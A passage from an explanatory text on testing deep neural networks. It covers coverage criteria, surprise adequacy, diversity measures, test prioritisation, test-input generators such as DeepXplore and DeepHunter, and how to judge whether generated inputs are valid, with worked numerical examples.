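Xie and colleagues reduce this number by following only the relevant neurons. For each input, they select the most relevant neurons in every layer until these account for a chosen share of the output score. The selected neurons form the input's *critical decision path*. Within each predicted class, they group the paths of the training images, so yellow cats might have one typical path and brown cats another.

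The criterion then compares a test image's path with the typical paths of its predicted class, one layer at a time. The similarity is the number of neurons in both paths divided by the number in at least one, so if six of ten neurons are shared, it is 0.6. For each layer of each typical path, the criterion divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and counts those that contain the similarity of at least one test image. A second version compares the activations along the paths instead of the lists of neurons.

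Xie and colleagues tested whether predictions depend on these paths by setting neurons to zero. In a VGG-16 network trained on small photographs, the critical path contained an average of 13.3% of the neurons in each layer. Switching these off changed the prediction for every training image, while switching off all the others changed only 1.5% of predictions. The result was weaker on larger ImageNet photographs, where the path contained 51.9% of the neurons and switching off the rest changed 13.9% of predictions. The method therefore finds neurons that the prediction depends on, though in some networks these are about half of all the neurons.

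### Cost and saturation

To be useful, a criterion has to be affordable and must not reach its maximum after a few inputs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compare the computing cost of most of these criteria. All of them require running every test input through the network once, so the differences lie in the work that comes on top:

| Criterion | Items | Extra work | Saturation |
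|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One per neuron | One comparison per neuron and input | Fast at a low threshold |
| K-multisection | k per neuron | A run over the training data; k records per neuron | Slow, with at least k inputs needed |
| Boundary and strong activation | Two or one per neuron | A run over the training data | Often stays low on ordinary inputs |
| Top-k | One per neuron | Ranking every layer for every input | Faster with a larger k |
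| Sign-sign | One per pair of neurons in adjacent layers | Comparing pairs of inputs | Slow without specially built inputs |
| Importance-driven | One per combination of clusters | Relevance and clustering on the training data | Slow with many important neurons |
| On-off paths | One per path and state | Grows exponentially with path length | Very slow |
| Critical paths | One per interval, layer and typical path | Relevance for every training and test input | Depends on the number of intervals |

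The main difficulty with k-multisection coverage is the memory it needs. ResNet-50, a photograph classifier with about 94,000 neurons, has 940 million sections when k is 10,000. Sign-sign coverage mainly requires too many comparisons, since 10,000 test inputs form about 50 million pairs, and a tester has to check each one against the pairs of neurons. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) excludes sign-sign coverage from its main experiments because of these "huge costs". Ren and colleagues also left it out when they tested language models, in which a tester must first decide what to count as a neuron.

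*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes DNNCov, a tool that computes the single-neuron criteria and all four of Sun and colleagues' criteria. Computing them together, so that they share some of the work, made the tool 2.5 times faster.

A tester can slow saturation by raising the threshold or adding sections, but this makes it harder to decide what score to aim for. Some items are impossible to cover, such as an activation above 0.5 for D, and in a large network nobody knows how many such items there are. Conventional programs can also contain code that never runs, but a programmer can read it and often work out why. When 22 neurons stay below the threshold on all 10,000 digits, the tester usually cannot tell whether the suite lacks some kind of digit or no digit could activate them.

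## Measuring how new and how varied test inputs are

Counting covered neurons does little to help a tester decide whether to add another image to a test suite. One image may activate more neurons than another for reasons unrelated to testing, and an activation far outside the training range counts the same as one just outside it. Other measures quantify how much an input differs from the training data, or how much the inputs in a suite differ from each other.

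### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed measuring how far a new input's activation trace is from those of the training data, a quantity they called *surprise adequacy*. An *activation trace* is the list of activations that an input produces in one or more chosen layers. With 100 neurons, each trace is a point in 100-dimensional space, and inputs that the network processes in similar ways have traces that lie close together. On this view, a good test suite ranges from familiar inputs to very surprising ones, but leaves out inputs so surprising that they test nothing useful, such as a traffic sign given to a classifier of animal photographs.

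The likelihood version estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. If α(x) is the trace of input x, and x₁, …, x_N are the training inputs, then

f(x) = (1/N) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)) and LSA(x) = −log f(x),

where K is a bell-shaped function that is highest at zero, so nearby training traces contribute most. Take a single neuron with training activations of 1 and 2, and let K be the standard normal curve. A new activation of 1.5 has a density of 0.352 and a surprise of 1.0, while an activation of 4 has a density of 0.029 and a surprise of 3.5. For a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare the input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, because a photograph can be ordinary in general but odd for a cat.

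The distance version uses two training inputs. Let a be the one whose trace is nearest to that of x among those that the network puts in the same class as x. Let b be the one from any other class whose trace is nearest to that of a. Then

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖,

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose that the traces lie on a line, with a at 1 and b at 4. An input at 2 that the network puts in a's class scores 1/3, and one at 3 scores 2/3. The denominator is 3 both times because it runs from a, not from the new input. Measuring it from the new input would give 1/2 and 2 instead.

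An input at −1 also scores 2/3, although it lies on the side of a away from the other class. The same score can therefore mean that an input is close to another class or that it is merely unusual. This version also needs classes, so it does not suit a network that outputs a steering angle.

To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, the tester chooses an upper limit U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. *Surprise coverage* is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input's surprise value. With U = 2 and ten buckets, the inputs scoring 1/3 and 2/3 fall into the second and fourth buckets, so coverage is 20%. An exact copy of a training input has a distance-based surprise of zero and covers no bucket. Each input covers at most one bucket, so a suite needs at least n inputs for full coverage.

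Kim, Feldt and Yoo evaluated surprise mostly with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make the model get them wrong. A simple classifier given only surprise values could tell these from ordinary images with an AUC of up to 1.00 on handwritten digits and 0.95 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Retraining on adversarial examples with a wider range of surprise values improved accuracy against such examples by up to 77.5%. These results are good evidence that surprise detects deliberate tampering, but most of the inputs a deployed model gets wrong are ordinary ones.

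### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, object to thresholds and buckets altogether, and also to treating neurons one at a time. Their measure, *Neural Coverage*, uses the covariance of each pair of neurons in a layer. If oᵢ is the output of neuron i and E is the average over the test inputs,

cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ])(oⱼ − E[oⱼ])].

The covariance is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. For i = j, it is the neuron's variance, which measures how widely its output spreads. The score of a layer with m neurons is

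(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

and the score of the network is the sum over its layers.

For the tiny network with neurons A, B, C and D, the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give variances that add up to 13/18. The absolute covariances of the six pairs add up to 11/18, and each pair counts twice, so the total is 35/18. Dividing by 16 gives 0.12. The tester can't judge from this number how much is left to do, as they could from a neuron coverage of 75%.

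Yuan and colleagues tested whether Neural Coverage responds to variety or just to quantity. They compared the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 with 10,000 slightly noisy copies of only 100 of them. On one network, the real images raised k-multisection coverage with 100 sections by 8.5 percentage points beyond what the training data had covered, but the noisy copies raised it by 27.0. Neural Coverage rose by 1.03 for the real images and by 0.05 for the copies. Scoring 10,000 images with Neural Coverage took 4.4 seconds, compared with 37 for likelihood-based surprise coverage and 433 for distance-based surprise coverage, which has to search the training traces for every test input.

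### What a coverage criterion needs

The formula is flawed because its value can fall when inputs are added to a test suite. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show this with a single neuron in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. Two test inputs give the neuron activations of +10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding two more inputs, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5.

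Because variance can fall as inputs are added, Yuan and colleagues accept new inputs only if they raise the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and accepting +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score is 100, and +5 and −5 are rejected because they would lower it. In the critique's experiments on real networks, the lowest score over 20 random orders of the same test images was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

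Kim, Humbatova and colleagues conclude that a coverage criterion should have three properties:

- Adding tests never lowers the score. If suite S is part of suite T, then f(S) ≤ f(T).
- The order of the tests makes no difference.
- The score has a known maximum, so that a developer can set a target and decide when to stop.

Neuron coverage has all three, and so does surprise coverage once the tester fixes U and the number of buckets. A known maximum can still be impossible to reach, as with neuron D at a threshold of 0.5. Neural Coverage has no maximum.

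The critique finds two further problems in how Neural Coverage adds up its numbers. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total score in every case. Very different patterns of covariance can also produce the same sum. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. The layer's total is 16 if the second neuron has a covariance of 1 with each of the others, which have none with each other. The total is also 16 if the first and third have a covariance of 2 and the second has none with either. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance table, which is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second, but they accept that this would not give the measure the three properties.

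There is still a good case for continuous measures. At a threshold of 0.75, activations of 0 and 0.74 count the same, although a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output. Results also depend on settings that nobody knows how to choose, such as bucket width. In one of Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the same CIFAR-10 images covered 489 surprise buckets of width 0.01, 146 of width 0.1 or 34 of width 1. Coverage can also saturate. The CIFAR-10 training images alone gave one network 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. Yuan and colleagues deliberately set no maximum for their measure and advise developers to push it as high as they can.

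A measure could be continuous and still never fall when tests are added. For the single neuron, the distance between the lowest and highest activation is 20 with or without +5 and −5, whatever the order of the tests. The equivalent for a whole layer is the volume of the region that the traces occupy. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues mention this possibility, but the volume may be hard to compute and would not give a percentage.

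Neural Coverage makes more sense as a measure of variety than as a measure of coverage. Average spread should fall when a suite gains more typical inputs, and a tester comparing two finished suites may want to know that. But it is not obvious whether variety should be judged by how inputs look to a person or by the activations they produce in a network. According to the critique, noisy copies that look identical to a person can produce different activations. In its experiment, copies of 100 well-chosen images produced almost the same distribution of activations as the full test set, while the distribution for copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed from the full set's by about 140 times as much. But a tester who wants to know how a detector handles new streets learns little from another noisy copy of an old street image, even if its activations are different.

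### Variety without the tested model's neurons

Testers often have no access to a model's activations, for instance when a supplier runs the model. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, measured the variety of images without running the tested model. They passed each image through a separate network, a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and used its activations in a late layer to describe the image's *features*, such as shapes and colours.

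Their most successful measure was *geometric diversity*. Let V be a table with one row per image and one column per feature, and Vᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped. The score of a set S is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ),

where det is the determinant. Each image is an arrow in the space of features, and G is the square of the volume that the arrows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) span a square, so G = 1. If the second image is (1, 0.1), almost a copy of the first, they span a thin sliver and G = 0.01. An exact duplicate makes the score zero, and so does having more images than features.

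Geometric diversity is not a coverage criterion either, because adding an input can lower the score. The image (1, 0) alone scores 1, and adding its near-copy lowers the score to 0.01. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size, as in the comparisons by Aghababaeyan and colleagues.

They first built sets of 100 images drawn from one to ten classes. Geometric diversity rose as they added classes. They dropped a measure based on how well the images compress together because it did not rise with the number of classes and took about an hour per set.

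The main experiment examined whether more varied test sets reveal more faults. A model may misclassify fifty images for the same reason, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped misclassified images with similar features, true labels and predicted labels, and counted each group as one fault. This gave 85 to 187 faults per model. To check the groups, they retrained two models on the original training data plus 85% of one group, and repeated this for each of the ten largest groups. The retrained models correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups are approximate, but they seem to reflect different causes.

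There were six combinations of a model and an image collection. For each, the researchers drew 60 random sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the number of faults in the set. This made 30 correlations per measure. The table shows how many were positive and statistically significant:

| Measure | Significant correlations out of 30 |
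|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron, boundary and strong-activation coverage | 2 each |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

Geometric diversity did best by a wide margin, but its correlations were modest. In four of the six combinations, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, so diversity accounted for about 6% to 15% of the variation in the ranking by faults. These figures are also closer together than expected from samples of only 60 sets, so the result needs an independent repetition. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage was significantly correlated with the share of images the model got wrong, so a varied set at best finds more kinds of mistake without finding more mistakes overall.

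A more basic objection is that VGG-16 features define both the diversity score and the faults. A set of inputs spread out in feature space might cover more groups of any kind, whether or not those groups involve mistakes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked this for two models by grouping the whole test set in the same way. Sets that covered more of these general groups did not contain significantly more faults. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because the faults still depend on which images have similar VGG-16 features.

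A different approach applies combinatorial testing to features that a network has learned from the inputs. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa that uses a *variational autoencoder*, a network trained to compress inputs and then reconstruct them, to reduce each input to a short list of numbers. The method measures how many combinations of these learned features a test suite covers. The score has a known maximum and cannot fall when the tester adds images. According to the critique, it correlates strongly with fault detection. However, learned features usually have no names, so a tester can't tell from a missing combination what kind of image to add, such as a photograph of a foggy night.

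### Choosing which inputs to label first

A company may record a million images a day but have the money to label only a thousand. *Test prioritisation* ranks unlabelled inputs so that people first label those the model has most likely got wrong. The usual score for a ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), where each misclassified input counts as a fault. If a model gets two of ten images wrong, the APFD is 0.9 when those two come first and 0.1 when they come last.

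A tester can use coverage to order inputs in two ways. The first is to rank inputs by how many items, such as neurons, each one covers, but the top-ranked inputs may all cover the same ones. The second is to repeatedly pick the input that covers the most items not yet covered, which gives more variety but takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. With surprise, the tester simply ranks inputs from most to least surprising.

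A much simpler method uses the model's confidence. A classifier usually outputs a probability p for each class, and the tester can start with the images whose highest probability is lowest. *DeepGini*, a method by Feng and colleagues, uses all the probabilities and ranks images by 1 − Σp². Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one image, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The simpler method ranks the first image higher because its top probability is lower, but DeepGini ranks the second higher, with a score of 0.56 against 0.50. With only two classes, both methods always give the same ranking.

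In the largest comparison, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated Feng and colleagues' work with 32,200 trained models and eight test sets. DeepGini, a confidence measure, was faster than surprise and neuron coverage, and better at finding misclassified inputs and choosing inputs for retraining. But it had no advantage over using the highest probability, or over entropy, another standard measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Testers therefore have little reason to start with anything more complicated than the highest probability.

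This result makes sense because surprise measures how unusual an input is, and a model can still classify an unusual image of a cat correctly. Confidence is more closely related to whether the model is right, although models can be confident and wrong. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) includes another way to estimate uncertainty, which is to run the network 10 or 100 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measure how much the answers vary.

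Since 2025, researchers have revived some of the ideas behind surprise to supplement measures of uncertainty. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons to distrust a prediction. On the line with class traces at 1 and 4, an input at 3 is *ambiguous* because it lies between the classes. An input at −1 is *atypical* because it is far from all the training data, though the model may still be confident about it. Their method, DuFP, estimates how densely each class's training traces surround the new trace in the network's second-to-last layer. It combines a score for how strongly the best rival class competes with the predicted one with a score for how sparse the predicted class's traces are around the new trace.

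Li and colleagues compared DuFP with 23 other methods on images and text, including corrupted and adversarial inputs. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four. Its average APFD was 4.6% to 32.3% higher than those of leading methods, including confidence-based ones. So confidence beats surprise when each is used alone, but a combination of ambiguity and atypicality may beat both. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and DuFP needs the training data and the model's activations, while confidence needs only the output. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) proposes a method that ranks inputs without the training data. It measures how much predictions for the same input vary across copies of the network saved during training.

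Whatever the method, the inputs at the top of the list are not a representative sample. If people label the first 1,000 images and find 400 mistakes, the model's error rate across all the images may be far below 40%. If the list is ranked from least to most confident, mistakes the model makes with high confidence will also tend to be near the bottom, where nobody looks. Testers should therefore label some randomly chosen images too, which lets them estimate accuracy and may reveal some of those mistakes.

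## Generating test inputs automatically and keeping them valid

Ranking a million recorded images does not help a tester who has no image of a foggy night. *Test input generators* produce new inputs, usually by changing existing ones until the model fails. Most of them repeat the same five steps:

1. Choose an existing input, called the *seed*.
2. Change it.
3. Run the model on the result.
4. Judge the output, usually by assuming that the right answer is still the seed's.
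5. Keep the changed input as a future seed if it scores well, even if the model got it right.

The last step turns a series of guesses into a search. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" probability of 0.95 and a slightly darker copy 0.60. The darker copy is not a failure, but it is a better starting point for the next change. The main methods differ in how they change inputs and which ones they keep:

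| Method | How it changes an input | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | Calculates which change to each pixel raises the score fastest | The latest version of one image |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Makes random changes | Inputs that produce new activations |
| Evolutionary search | Makes random changes and combines pairs of good inputs | The best few in each generation |
| Generative model | Changes a list of numbers from which a network draws the image | Depends on the search method that steers it |

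### DeepXplore

DeepXplore, the tool by Pei and colleagues, uses gradient search. Its oracle is disagreement between several networks trained for the same task, so its seeds need no labels. It works as follows:

1. It takes a seed that all the networks put in the same class c, such as "cat", and picks one network, j, at random. The aim is to change j's answer but not the others'.
2. It picks a neuron n that no test has yet pushed above the threshold t, and calculates the objective

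   Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x),

   where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n.
3. It calculates the objective's *gradient*, which has one number per pixel for how fast the objective rises as that pixel gets brighter.
4. It adjusts the gradient so that the image stays plausible, and replaces x with x + s × gradient, where s is the step size.
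5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until network j disagrees with the others. It then saves the image, records the neurons covered and moves on to the next seed, until neuron coverage reaches the tester's target.

Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights and leaves the inputs alone, whereas DeepXplore does the reverse.

Suppose three networks assign a seed input probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for the class "cat", and the third network is j. With λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0.1 and an activation of 0.2 for the chosen neuron, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.02 = 0.82. If a few steps reduce the third probability to 0.3 and raise the activation to 0.6, while the other two probabilities stay the same, the objective becomes 1.46. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, the third network now predicts "dog".

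A larger λ₁ gives more weight to changing model j's answer and less to preserving the other models' answers. A larger λ₂ gives more weight to activating new neurons than to finding disagreements. In one experiment with digits, raising λ₂ from 0 to 1 reduced the disagreements found from 871 to 776. A large step size can make the search jump back and forth past its goal, and a small one makes it slow.

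Without constraints, gradient search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues used three kinds of constraint for images. The lighting constraint allows DeepXplore only to brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount. The second confines changes to a single rectangle, as if something were blocking part of the lens. The third allows only small dark patches, which imitate dirt. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions but not remove any, so the app should still work.

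Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks: reading digits, classifying photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. The networks had 132,057 neurons in total. With 2,000 seeds per network, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused a disagreement. One steering network correctly turned left for one image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy. On average, DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen test inputs and 33.2% more than the same number of adversarial examples.

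The researchers also added 100 of the generated images to the 60,000 training images of three digit-recognition networks, labeling them by majority vote among the networks. Retraining with these images gave 1% to 3% higher accuracy than retraining with the same number of random or adversarial images. A 3% difference is puzzling, because networks of these designs already classified 98.3% to 99.0% of the test digits correctly. Perhaps retraining with the other images lowered accuracy, or the networks in this experiment started with lower accuracy.

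DeepXplore needs access to the networks' weights, and the networks must differ enough to disagree. For two digit-recognition networks with the same design, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when their training sets differed by one image, but took 257 steps on average to find one when the sets differed by 10,000 images.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

*Fuzzing* is a long-established way to test conventional software by running it on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer keeps an altered input if it makes the program run code that no earlier input ran. That rule is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) compares activations instead. For each input it keeps, it stores a trace of the network's activations, often from just the last layer or the one before it. It keeps a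 new input only if its trace is more than a distance L from the nearest stored one. If L is 1 and the stored traces are at 0 and 3 on a line, TensorFuzz keeps an input whose trace is at 1.5 and discards one whose trace is at 0.5. With a very small L, nearly every input would count as new.

TensorFuzz changes images by adding random noise, and text by deleting, inserting or replacing a character. The tester specifies what counts as a failure. In one experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately poor implementation of the error measure used in training. The classifier was 98% accurate and no MNIST image caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs for which the calculation returned "not a number". According to Ben Braiek and Khomh, TensorFuzz did better than random search at this task and at finding inputs on which a network disagreed with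 a copy of itself that stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

An image that looks like static can still reveal a numerical error, because the program should not return "not a number" for any image. But a wrong label counts as a failure only if someone can say what the right label is. As Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) explain in *DeepHunter*, this creates a dilemma, because small changes keep the image meaningful but rarely cause a failure, while large ones cause many failures that may be meaningless.

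DeepHunter therefore replaces random noise with eight ordinary image changes. Four of them (shifting, scaling, slanting and rotating) move pixels, and DeepHunter applies at most one of these to any image, because several in a row could make it unrecognisable. The other four change contrast, brightness, blur or noise. The program can repeat them as long as the result passes one of two checks:

- the number of changed pixels is below a share α of the image, in which case each may change by any amount;
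- no pixel has changed by as much as β × 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white.

With α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 pixels of a 28 by 28 digit may change completely, or all 784 may change by less than 51. If DeepHunter has rotated the image, it compares pixels with the rotated version, because the rotation would otherwise count as a large change. The 2019 conference version of *DeepHunter* reports that 98% of the changed images were valid and kept the seed's meaning.

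DeepHunter also runs images in batches, lets the tester choose among six coverage criteria, and favours seeds it has rarely used. TensorFuzz favours recently added inputs, which can keep it working on descendants of the same few images. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured this effect in four image collections, starting from every test image that a network classified correctly. After 15,000 rounds, only 7% of the original images had led to a failure under TensorFuzz's selection rule, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's and 78% under the paper's own rule, which skips the descendants of any original image after about 100 changes.

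Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on other generated images by an average of 78 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the original test images by 0.4 points. The generator collects only images that the original network got wrong, so accuracy on them presumably started near zero, which makes the 78-point rise less impressive.

### Evolutionary search and generative models

Evolutionary search needs only the model's output probabilities. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, score each image by

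fitness(x) = p(expected class) − highest p(any other class).

An image with probabilities of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog" scores 0.50, and one with 0.45 and 0.40 scores 0.05. A negative score means the classifier no longer labels the image "cat". The search keeps the 10 lowest-scoring images in a population of 25, combines random pairs of them, adds random changes, and repeats this up to 250 times. If the best score stops improving, the search doubles the size of the changes.

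Combining two photographs pixel by pixel would give a meaningless mixture, so Maryam and colleagues search the inputs of a *generative model*, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, into an image. A small change to the vector can alter the pose of a cat or the slant of a digit, which no small change to individual pixels could do. They compared variational autoencoders with two other generative models. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) is trained to produce images that a second network, trained to tell real images from artificial ones, classifies as real. A *diffusion model* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a written description.

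These models can generate images far from any seed. This makes them useful for exploration, but the seed's label is less likely to still apply.

### What counts as valid

A conventional program can check its own inputs, as when a square-root function rejects −4, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car will still name an animal. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a *valid input* as one to which a human expert can confidently assign one of the task's labels. The input does not have to look realistic, so a photograph of a dog with its colours inverted may still be valid for an animal classifier.

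A generated "failure" can be worthless in three ways:

- **The image belongs to no class.** A generator may turn a handwritten 5 into a scribble. Whatever digit the classifier names, the answer reveals little about how it reads digits.
- **Its true label has changed.** The generator may close the lower loop of the 5, making it a 6. The image is valid, and the answer "6" is right, but the test still expects "5" and reports a failure.
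- **It is possible but will not occur in use.** A generator may add snow to an image from a camera that counts people inside a shopping mall. Anyone can still count the people, but the camera will never have to.

Riccio and Tonella's definition excludes only the scribble. Someone has to label the new image without relying on the seed's label to find the 6, and testers need a description of the operating domain to exclude the snow.

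### How many generated inputs are valid

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet photographs of pizza. All the generated images were ones that the classifier had "failed". Two people from a crowdsourcing site judged each image, 220 people in all, and the researchers excluded images on which the two disagreed about validity. Each cell gives the percentage that people judged invalid, followed by the percentage of valid images whose label had changed:

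| Generator | What it changes | Digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 19 / 8 | 23 / 21 | 10 / 6 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels, very slightly | 0 / 1 | 4 / 50 | 0 / 5 |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 0 / 42 | 10 / 91 | 40 / 17 |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of a generative model | 1 / 46 | 19 / 54 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that form the digit | 0 / 7 | 39 / 91 | not tested |

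A valid image may not reveal a real mistake, because it may no longer show the original digit. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit, so about 8% of the reported failures were real mistakes by the classifier. The house-number figures may be too favourable. The two judges agreed on only 68% to 76% of the images, and the excluded ones were presumably the hardest to recognise. The pizza figures are less certain because each generator made only 20 images.

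Paying people to check every image is expensive, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the classifier. If the autoencoder's reconstruction error on a new image exceeds a limit, the validator treats the image as unlike the training data and marks it invalid. SelfOracle sets this limit from the errors on the training images, while DAIV also uses images from a different task, such as animals and vehicles for a classifier of house numbers.

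The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images on average, but they failed badly in some cases. SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 DeepXplore digits that people called valid and accepted all 18 that people called invalid. Every training image has a black background, but the backgrounds of DeepXplore's digits were often not quite black, which was enough to make the reconstruction poor. Both validators accepted every pizza image, including four Sinvad images that people had judged invalid. An autoencoder trained on a large, varied collection can apparently reconstruct meaningless images too, because they contain familiar textures. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

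*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of the difference between images and uses *active learning*, in which the program picks examples for a person to label as it learns. This approach had an average accuracy at least 12.9% higher than the methods it was compared with, and active learning accounted for 7.5% of that.

### Whether newer generators are better

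Maryam and colleagues had 364 people check images from their three kinds of generative model. From their counts, it is possible to calculate the share of reported failures that both judges called valid and that kept the seed's label. These figures are for the larger of the two step sizes they tried:

| Images | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
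| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The diffusion model was much better on CIFAR-10 and pizza but worst on the grey digits and the house numbers. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model first trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to grey digits, but this would not explain its poor results on the house numbers, which are in colour. The autoencoder's good results on teddy bears and pizza come from few images, because the classifier recognised only 14 and 25 of its 100 starting images, respectively.

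*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyNeA, which attaches a small trainable network to a fixed diffusion model and uses gradients to steer the model more precisely. HyNeA first generates an image that the classifier gets right. It then adjusts the added network until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, while a penalty keeps the image close to the first version. On ImageNet, HyNeA ran the tested classifier about 25 times per image, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry, an evolutionary method that uses a GAN.

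People confirmed that HyNeA's images still showed the original class in 79% of judgements, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, an evolutionary method that uses a diffusion model. They rated the images' realism at 0.75, 0.39 and 0.44, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity has therefore improved, at least on photographs, but the study was small. It had 20 participants, 20 HyNeA images and only 4 GIFTbench images, and agreement between participants was weak (κ = 0.34).

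Language models can generate text inputs, just as diffusion models can generate images. The label can change with text too, as in the earlier example of replacing "car" with "vehicle".

### Strict and loose filters

A generator can often produce more valid images by staying close to typical ones, but it then explores less. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this with a GAN. If w is a latent vector and w̄ is the average one, they replace w with

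w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Setting ψ to 1 leaves the images unchanged, and smaller values pull every image toward the average. For handwritten digits, reducing ψ from 1 to 0.6 raised the share of images that people called valid from 44% to 80%, but the average visual difference between the valid images fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Each percentage comes from only 25 images. Reducing ψ only as far as each seed required improved both measures over ψ = 1, with 60% of the images valid and an average difference of 0.252.

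Filters that run after generation involve a similar choice. With β = 0.2, DeepHunter's rule would reject a photograph in which every pixel is 60 steps brighter, although a person would see the same scene in brighter light. It would accept a digit in which 15 pixels have changed completely, which might be enough to turn a 3 into an 8. Vekariya and colleagues left out strict pixel limits because fog and changes in lighting affect the whole image.

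Validators that compare images with the training data have a more serious drawback, because they tend to reject kinds of images that the training data lack. DeepJanus generated black-and-white house numbers, and SelfOracle rejected all 46 that people could read. If such signs exist, a tester would want to know how the classifier handles them, but SelfOracle would filter out those tests.

Suppose a generator reports 1,000 failures, of which 400 are real, and a filter correctly classifies 78% of the real failures and 78% of the false ones. It passes 312 real failures and 132 false ones, so the share of real failures rises from 40% to 70%, but 88 real ones are lost. A developer who will look at every image anyway may prefer a looser filter, since dismissing a false failure takes only a few seconds. A tester who retrains the model automatically needs a stricter one, because a 6 labelled "5" would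 train the model to misclassify. Either can estimate how many real failures the filter is discarding by checking a random sample of the rejected images by hand.

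## Whether high coverage shows that a test suite is good

Suppose that a test suite for the cat-and-dog classifier has 95% neuron coverage. Treating this as good news means accepting most or all of the following claims:

1. When a neuron's activation exceeds the threshold, a distinct part of what the network has learned has run.
2. Test suites that reach more of these parts reveal more faults.
3. Those faults occur on inputs that matter.
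4. Generating tests to raise coverage, or retraining the model on such tests, improves the testing or the model.

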